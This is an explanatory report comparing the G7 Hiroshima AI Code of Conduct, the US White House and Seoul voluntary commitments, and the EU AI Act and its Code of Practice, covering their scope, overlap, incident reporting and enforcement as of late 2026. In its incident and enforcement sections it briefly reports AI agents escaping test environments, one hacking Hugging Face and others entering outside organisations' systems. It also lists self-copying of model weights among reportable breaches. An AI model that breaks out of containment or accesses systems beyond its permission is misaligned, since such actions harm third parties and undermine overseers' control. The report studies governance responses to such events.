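# The Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct compared with US voluntary commitments and EU rules

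## What are the Hiroshima Code, the US and Seoul commitments, and the EU rules?

The Hiroshima Code, or *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the European Union also takes part, issued it on 30 October 2023. It is one of several documents from 2023 to 2025 that set out what governments expect of AI developers. Three others cover many of the same topics: the commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023 on, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act with its accompanying Code of Practice. Only the AI Act is binding law. Large developers such as Google and OpenAI have to deal with all of these documents at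 once, so it matters to them how far the documents agree.

### The White House commitments

The American commitments came first. In July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies, named in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. That made sixteen, by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

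The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm) and to involve outside experts in the testing. They promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and leaks, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, which concern public trust, are to label AI-made sound and images with watermarks or other marks of origin, to report publicly on what each significant new model can and cannot do, to research societal risks such as bias, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

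The US voluntary commitments are not law. The companies said they intend the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

The September companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It adds a sentence on how responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI, and it makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts. As Wang and colleagues point out, some signatories largely do not develop their own models, which may explain the edits. The September text also has a different rule for which models it covers.

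### The Hiroshima Code

In the July document, the White House said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 was already working on one through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it had launched in May 2023 at its summit in that city under Japan's presidency. The Biden administration consulted twenty governments on its own commitments, including the other six G7 members, and described those commitments as a complement to the Hiroshima process.

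The G7 leaders issued the code together with a companion set of guiding principles. Under its eleven actions, developers should:

1. test for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, before and after release;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish reports on its capabilities, limits and appropriate uses;
4. share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers;
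5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
7. mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible;
8. do research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. direct AI at problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards;
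11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Sixteen companies signed up to the White House commitments, but none has signed the Hiroshima Code, which has no list of signatories. The G7 wrote that organisations "may endorse" it, and meant universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as businesses. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, lists 66 countries and regions in a "Friends Group" of supporting governments and 38 organisations in a "Partners' Community" as of March 2026. The 38 include the World Bank and CAIDP itself, so membership is weak evidence that an organisation is a developer that follows the code's eleven actions. Developers' own accounts of their practice are better evidence. By May 2026, 25 organisations had published such accounts through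 a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy.

The G7 called the code a "living document", to be reviewed and updated as necessary, and left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. One country may therefore turn an action into a statute while another leaves it as advice, and both can claim to be implementing the code. The G7 called on organisations to follow the actions while governments developed more lasting and detailed rules, much as the White House commitments were meant to last until regulation was in place.

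### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and seven from elsewhere: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The range of countries was new, since only Cohere among those seven had already made commitments to the White House.

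The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is narrower than the two earlier texts, but its central commitment is more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set danger level. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the framework, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep its models below them. If it cannot keep a model below the thresholds, it has promised not to develop or deploy that model at all. The companies also made two further groups of promises, on internal accountability and on openness towards governments and the public, and affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

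These promises are also voluntary, and only some companies have carried out the central one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, by which time the commitments had twenty signatories.

### The AI Act and the EU Code of Practice

The European rules have two layers. The first is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024. It binds every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it has signed anything. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that developers can build into many products. The duties for providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2025.

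Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models generally. A provider must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the content it used for training, and give firms that build on its model the information they need to understand it.

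Article 55 adds duties for a much smaller group, the providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Paul Weiss (2025), a law firm, summarises systemic risk as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so far or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread through the products built on the model. Help with making chemical or biological weapons is one example, and loss of control over a model is another. (The phrase "systemic risks" occurs in the Hiroshima Code as well, but the G7 did not define it there, and it triggers nothing.)

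The second layer is the EU Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and providers have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories gain an accepted way to prove that they meet those duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods of proof. Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the Act, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

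This code is also a stopgap, meant to serve until European standards for general-purpose models exist. Authorities will presume that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list did not include Meta or Nvidia, which had both made the White House and Seoul commitments, or any of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul. Seven companies had signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere,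 Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Which models each text covers

The Hiroshima Code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that serve as the basis for many applications) and generative AI. The G7 set no threshold or test, so each organisation decides for itself whether its systems qualify. Organisations have applied the label broadly. The first seventeen to report on how they follow the code, in April 2025, included a preparatory school as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

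Where the White House's July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. This excluded existing models and most new models from companies behind the leaders, so a company such as Salesforce or IBM could have signed the July text and had very few obligations under it. The September version instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. Wang and colleagues treat this as a change to the scope of the commitments in general, though the September fact sheet names only the eight new companies as committing to the list of commitments.

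In Seoul, governments and companies defined "frontier AI" by capability, as general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models. A company is therefore covered even if its model only matches the most advanced ones, and the threshold rises as those models improve.

Only the AI Act sets a numerical threshold. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models well below the frontier, so it doesn't need one. For Article 55, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Training computation measures ability only indirectly, but a company can calculate it in advance, without having to judge how its model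 compares with others.

The same model can meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a cheaper model that turns out weaker than its flagship. The EU presumption of systemic risk applies to the new model. The model-specific White House commitments, as worded in September 2023, do not, because the company already has a stronger model. Whether the Seoul commitments apply depends on whether the new model still matches the best models anywhere, and the company decides for itself whether the Hiroshima Code applies.

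### The position in December 2026

The wording of the voluntary texts has barely changed. CAIDP's chronology, which runs to March 2026, shows no new version of the Hiroshima Code, although the Code is meant to be a living document. The OECD is revising its questionnaire instead. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows one update since publication, on 7 February 2025, when the government added companies to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. In August 2026, the Commission's page still presented the EU Code of Practice of July 2025.

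The status of the White House commitments is doubtful. Biden followed them in October 2023 with an executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The commitments did not depend on that order, since fifteen of the sixteen companies had made them before it was issued, and Wang and colleagues write that the rescission did not undo them. They still stand on their own terms, but the official copies are now in an archive of the Biden White House, and the current administration has turned to its own voluntary arrangements. In July 2026 it was negotiating standards for the release of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). It finalised a framework for testing such models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

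On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All but SpaceX had also made the 2023 commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which are not party to the new accord. Its steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open the possibility that these steps might later become law. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards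 in place by 31 January 2027, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

In the United States, binding duties on frontier developers have come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It is unclear whether such laws end the 2023 commitments, because the companies promised to keep them until "regulations" on substantially the same issues came into force, without specifying whose regulations would count.

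## Where do they ask companies for the same things?

All four texts cover testing a model by attacking it, keeping it secure, recording what it can and cannot do, and telling governments about serious dangers. On other subjects, the three voluntary texts are much closer to one another than to the AI Act. Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart in both the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments, but only four have one in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

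The first eight rows of the table follow the White House text of July 2023. The last three rows contain the actions in the G7's code that don't match any single American commitment. For Seoul, "list" means the best practices that the companies affirmed, and Roman numerals refer to numbered paragraphs in the UK government's text. The last column follows the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, and an unofficial copy of *Article 55* from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

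| Subject | White House commitments | Hiroshima Code | Seoul commitments | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 | Action 1 | List; I | Article 55: adversarial testing |
| Sharing information about dangers | 2 | Action 4 | List; VII | Partly. Article 55: reports of serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | Action 6 | List; III | Article 55: cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure |
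| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 4 | Action 2 | List | None |
| Marking AI-generated content | 5 | Action 7 | List | None (Article 50 covers it) |
| Reporting on capabilities, limits and uses | 6 | Action 3 | List | Article 53: documentation for authorities and for firms that build on the model |
| Research on risks | 7 | Action 8 | List; V | None |
| Society's greatest challenges | 8 | Action 9 | List | None |
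| Governance and risk management policies | None | Action 5 | VI, and the safety framework | Partly. Article 55: assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| Technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Action 10 | V | No duty to help develop them; following them is one way to comply |
| Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | Partly: privacy, in 7 | Action 11 | None | Article 53: copyright policy and public summary of training content |

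Some of these matches are only partial. Action 2 is mostly about watching for incidents and misuse after release, and of this the White House text includes only the rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Red-teaming is a closer match. The White House named five areas for testers to focus on: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The G7 kept all five and added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could harm a whole city or community.

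In the US voluntary commitments, companies promised to test their models and publish results, but none of the eight commitments obliges them to fix the problems that testing reveals. The closest is a general promise, under commitment 7, to work on managing AI's risks "proactively". The Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments and Article 55 all explicitly call on developers to reduce the risks they find.

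### Shared wording

Several passages of the Hiroshima Code repeat the White House text almost word for word. Under both, companies should set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and the next thirteen words, which compare it with the protection of trade secrets, are identical. Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses. In both, the hidden data that marks AI-generated content should include "an identifier of the service or model" that produced it, but need not include details of the user. The passages on cyberattacks share a run of 27 words, including the caveat that such capabilities can also be useful for defence. Matches this long are not a coincidence, so either the G7's drafters worked from the American text or both groups worked from a common draft.

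The Seoul list gives all eight White House commitments in their original order, mostly in the words of their headings. It makes a few small changes to the July text, such as replacing "incent" with "incentivize" and "society's greatest challenges" with "the world's greatest challenges". The Hiroshima Code has the same wording as the Seoul list in both places. This is only slight evidence that the Seoul list drew on the Code, since any editor might make the same changes, but the UK government's announcement lists both the US commitments and the Code among the agreements the Seoul commitments build on.

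Articles 53 and 55 share no passages of this kind with the voluntary texts. The overlap there is in subject matter.

### What all four share, and what only some contain

The four texts overlap most clearly on testing and security. Under each of them, a developer of a leading model has to test it adversarially and protect it from theft.

The texts match less closely on reporting, because the audiences differ. Under the three voluntary texts, companies report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Under Article 53, a provider documents much the same information for the authorities and for firms that build on the model. The only document it must publish is a summary of training content, which neither the White House nor the Seoul text mentions.

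The texts also partly agree on telling governments about dangers. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code cover sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In Seoul, companies promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The corresponding duty in Article 55 is to report serious incidents. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in the laboratory, before anyone is harmed, therefore has information to share under the voluntary texts but may not have to report it to the AI Office.

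This core applies in full only to models with systemic risk, because the Act's duties on testing, security and incidents are all in Article 55, which does not cover other models. A provider of one of these other models does not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and other firms if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights and basic information public.

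Articles 53 and 55 don't cover three subjects of the White House commitments: outside reports of flaws, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The last two concern what a company chooses to study and build, whereas the articles regulate models it has already decided to put on the market.

The Act's rule on marking AI-generated content is also outside those articles, in Article 50. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, according to the European Commission. The duty began on 2 August 2026, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A comparison limited to Articles 53 and 55 would therefore understate how far the Act agrees with the voluntary texts.

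Of the three remaining actions in the Hiroshima Code, the one on governance policies is closest to the Seoul commitments, under which companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources for safety. All the other texts have provisions similar to the action on technical standards. The White House companies promised to develop shared safety standards and to work with standards bodies on marking content, and the Seoul companies promised to contribute to international standards. Under the AI Act, standards are mainly a way to prove compliance.

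The Hiroshima Code and the AI Act both cover copyright. Developers should respect copyright under Action 11 of the Code, and Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The White House commitments mention privacy and include a promise to protect the companies' own intellectual property against theft, but neither they nor the Seoul commitments cover the rights of people whose work is in the training data.

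The Hiroshima Code contains a looser version of even the most distinctive Seoul promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. The G7 wrote in the Code's introduction that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The White House commitments have no such passage.

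### Published comparisons

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 study by Howell and Ifayemi, compares the documentation expected of developers under eight frameworks. They wrote it for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, civil society groups and academics. Documentation here means information that a developer records for regulators, for firms that build on its model, or for the public. The study covers the Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments, the AI Act, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, the British government's white paper on AI, the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's AI convention. For each one, Howell and Ifayemi recorded which documents developers should produce and at what stage of a model's life. They also consulted outside experts and tested their early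 conclusions at a workshop.

Four kinds of document appeared most often in the frameworks: technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. The frameworks also agreed on topics developers should cover, including a model's architecture, training data, capabilities, test results and appropriate uses. But most gave little detail on what belongs in each document, and none prescribed a form. For instance, the G7 asks for "meaningful information" in transparency reports but does not explain what would count as meaningful.

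Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflicts between the frameworks, which they thought unsurprising because many of them contained little detail. Vague instructions rarely contradict each other, which weakens the finding. They expected inconsistencies to become more likely once the EU and others filled in the details. The EU Code of Practice came out after their study.

They are less reliable on incidents. They write that the Hiroshima Code recommends recording incidents but does not address reporting by model providers. But under action 4, developers should work towards reporting incidents to one another and to governments, and one of their own tables lists this action correctly.

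The study also leaves out the White House commitments. It instead covers the executive order, which required developers of very powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the Department of Commerce, not to publish a report on each significant new model. The commitments would fit only part of the convergence that Howell and Ifayemi describe, because Commitment 6 covers capabilities, limitations, test results and appropriate uses, but not architecture or training data.

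Three other publications also discuss some of the texts:

- CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper by a Washington think tank, compares the Hiroshima Code with the AI Act alone.
- Schildkraut and Millar (2023), in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, discuss the Hiroshima Code, the White House commitments and the draft AI Act. They wrote five months before the Seoul summit.
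- Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), a law firm's memorandum, summarises the Hiroshima Code and mentions the US commitments and the draft Act only as background.

None of these four publications covers all four texts. Howell and Ifayemi cover three, and so do Schildkraut and Millar, who had only a draft of the AI Act to work from.

Schildkraut and Millar, lawyers at Arnold & Porter, doubt that the overlap means much. They point to the G7's statement that each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way, and conclude that there is no consensus beneath the high-level principles on how to regulate even the most advanced AI. This fairly describes the gap between the Hiroshima Code and the AI Act. It fits the Code and the White House commitments less well, because they agree on particulars such as bug bounties and what a watermark should contain.

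### Why the texts overlap

The same governments worked on several of the texts at the same time. In May 2023, soon after the G7 started the Hiroshima process, EU and US officials announced at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council that they would draft a code of conduct and propose it to the G7, according to Schildkraut and Millar. The White House commitments followed in July, after consultation with the other G7 members.

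Schildkraut and Millar report that the EU wanted the code to follow the AI Act's requirements and that the US resisted. They name no source, so this claim deserves less weight than the publicly announced plan to write a draft.

The finished code is consistent with their account. Most of its substance follows the White House commitments, but it also repeatedly uses terms typical of EU product law, such as "placement on the market", "technical documentation" and "instructions for use". None of these phrases appears in the White House or Seoul texts, whereas the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as a legal term. Action 11, which protects copyright, is also closer to the Act than to anything the American companies promised. The wording suggests a compromise in which the US supplied most of the content and the EU added to it, though it cannot show which government proposed which passage.

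The Hiroshima Code may in turn have influenced the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act told CSIS that the Code had directly inspired some sections. The timing allows for this because the rules for general-purpose models were among the last points the EU institutions settled. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the institutions reached a compromise on these rules on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 issued the Code.

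The evidence is thin, however. CSIS does not name the members or say how many there were. The Japanese government, which held the G7 presidency when the Code was written, paid for the paper. The paper's one example is the provision on codes of practice, now Article 56, under which the AI Office is to take "international approaches" into account. The passage CSIS quotes does not mention the Hiroshima Code by name.

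The links between the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments are better documented. Besides the British announcement, the declaration that governments adopted at the Seoul summit, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both in a single paragraph. In it, the governments promised to keep supporting the Code's practical use and took note of the companies' new commitments.

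## Where do they differ in detail and in legal force?

The texts differ most in how precisely they define duties and in what can happen to a company that ignores them. Prović (2025) compares the EU Code of Practice with the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, and British and American guidance in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief written with Lisa Soder and published by the think tank interface in July 2025. Prović and Soder argue that international texts on advanced AI largely agree on what developers should do, except on copyright, and that the EU rules stand out in how they go about it.

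Prović is also a policy officer at the AI Office, which supervises the companies in question, and the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. This is a reason to be wary of the brief's praise for the EU Code, but it matters less for the comparison, which anyone can check against the texts. The table shows this check for three duties.

| Duty | White House commitments | Hiroshima Code | Seoul commitments | AI Act and EU Code of Practice |
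|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing specific | Manage data quality; safeguard privacy and copyright | Nothing specific | Publish a summary of training content; have a copyright policy |
| Incidents | Share information about dangers with companies and governments | Keep records of reported incidents; work towards reporting them | Share sensitive details with trusted bodies | Report serious incidents to the AI Office, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days |
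| Dangerous capabilities | Test for named dangers and publish results | Test for listed risks and reduce them | Set thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks will exceed them | Define measurable risk tiers; proceed only if the risks are acceptable; justify the decision to the AI Office |

### Training data

In Action 11 of the Hiroshima Code, which covers data quality, privacy and intellectual property, the G7 only "encouraged" developers to take appropriate measures. Its examples include transparency, privacy-preserving training techniques, and tests that a system does not reveal confidential data. A developer could follow this advice without publishing anything.

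Article 53 of the AI Act requires a public summary of training content and a copyright policy. EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their works mined for data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the policy must provide for identifying and respecting those opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology. Companies that sign the EU Code also promise to keep the policy up to date and carry it out. None of this settles whether the training was lawful, which Prović and Soder say is for the courts to decide.

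The EU duties are more concrete than the G7's advice, but they cover less. Neither document obliges a provider to improve its data. A company could train a model on badly skewed material and still meet both requirements if it summarised that material accurately and respected every opt-out. Personal data comes under a different law, the GDPR, which European authorities were applying to AI before the EU adopted the AI Act. Schildkraut and Millar cite Italy's data protection authority, which banned a leading generative AI service for several weeks in 2023.

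The texts differ on training data in both substance and method. The public summary is a second exception to interface's thesis, after copyright, because none of the voluntary texts calls for one.

### Incidents

The Hiroshima Code encourages developers to document the incidents that others report to them. Under the Code, they should also "work towards" reporting incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia. The G7 did not define an incident or set a deadline. The White House and Seoul texts have no provision specifically on incidents, only broader promises to share information about dangers.

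Under Article 55 of the AI Act, reports of serious incidents are due "without undue delay", and the EU Code of Practice turns this phrase into a timetable. Under its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage;
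- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident, even indirectly. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. These deadlines come from the EU Code, not the Act, so a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report without undue delay but has no fixed deadline.

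It is less clear which incidents count as serious. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the reporting criteria among the questions that the EU Code leaves open in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The question arose in practice in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in the consultancy blog post *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as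 "RubyGems".

The EU duty also covers fewer recipients than the G7's. Reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The G7 wanted developers to inform one another and the public as well, which could help a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

On incident reporting, the interface thesis works fairly well for the Hiroshima Code and the EU rules. Both cover reporting, and the EU rules also specify who receives a report, when it is due and what it must contain. The thesis works less well for the White House and Seoul commitments, which let a company share what it knows about dangerous capabilities without ever reporting an incident.

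### Dangerous capabilities

The Hiroshima Code lists seven kinds of risk for testers to "devote attention to" as appropriate, and developers should reduce the risks they find. Neither the Code nor the White House commitments specify how dangerous a capability must be before a developer should hold a model back.

The Seoul commitments introduced one, in the form of the thresholds above which companies promised not to go ahead with a model.

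The EU Code has a similar rule, with a detailed procedure for reaching the decision. A signatory identifies the systemic risks its model could pose and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in terms of the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's capabilities or users find ways around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

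Suppose tests place a model's ability to help with cyberattacks just below a company's threshold. The company can release the model under the Seoul commitments, but the EU Code also requires it to allow for errors in the tests, so it may have to delay the release.

A signatory also has to explain its decision to the AI Office in a report on the model, normally by the time of release. The report includes the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Independent outside evaluators have to test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search.

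Under both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU Code has stricter rules on procedure and evidence, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. It also exempts any model from its security measures if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. The Hiroshima Code's action on security has no such exemption.

The EU's duty to have a safety framework is the best evidence for interface's thesis. Prović and Soder point out that the required framework resembles policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. But the Seoul commitments, not the two texts of 2023, share the EU's underlying idea. The 2023 texts have no thresholds, so they also differ from the EU Code in substance.

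### Which risks count

The Hiroshima Code addresses values more broadly than the EU Code does. Its introduction calls on organisations to respect human rights, due process, diversity, fairness and democracy, and refers companies to the UN's principles on business and human rights. Its list of risks includes discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, and its research priorities include protecting children. Under action 9, developers should support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and teach the public about AI.

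Every signatory of the EU Code's safety chapter has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Human rights and democracy appear in the EU Code as things that manipulation could undermine. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, with prompts that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. But a risk found this way counts only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires, among other things, that it be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also pose a risk of discrimination in hiring, for example, so a company could argue that this risk falls outside the definition.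 The Hiroshima Code, by contrast, already includes bias in its list of risks.

The G7 put everything in a single list for developers, while EU law deals with many of these risks at the point where someone uses AI, not in the duties of those who build general-purpose models. The absence of these risks from those duties does not mean that the EU cares less about rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, for instance, that from 2 December 2027 certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them.

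The same division applies to marking AI-generated content, which falls under Article 50 of the AI Act and not under the duties for general-purpose models. A company can therefore follow all three chapters of the EU Code and still fail to mark its output as the law requires. By August 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate EU code of practice for marking, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

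### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches its duties on general-purpose models under the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can also evaluate models, order companies to take specific measures and restrict a model's access to the market.

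A company that signs the EU Code is still subject to these powers, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because it may show compliance by other means.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including companies that had not published the required summary of training data, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques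 de sécurité*. That duty is one of the most concrete in the Act, but in its first year many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and after that a fine.

In October, news reports linked the requests to particular incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on Euronews reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents after their agents got into outside organisations' systems, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. None of these reports,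 the latest from 2 December 2026, mentions a fine being imposed.

A shortage of staff may limit enforcement. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

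The second is the law's scope. The Act may not cover models that escape during testing, a problem raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. If they are right, the binding text has a gap that the voluntary ones do not. The Hiroshima Code applies to design and development as well as use, and the promises companies made in Seoul cover developing models as well as releasing them.

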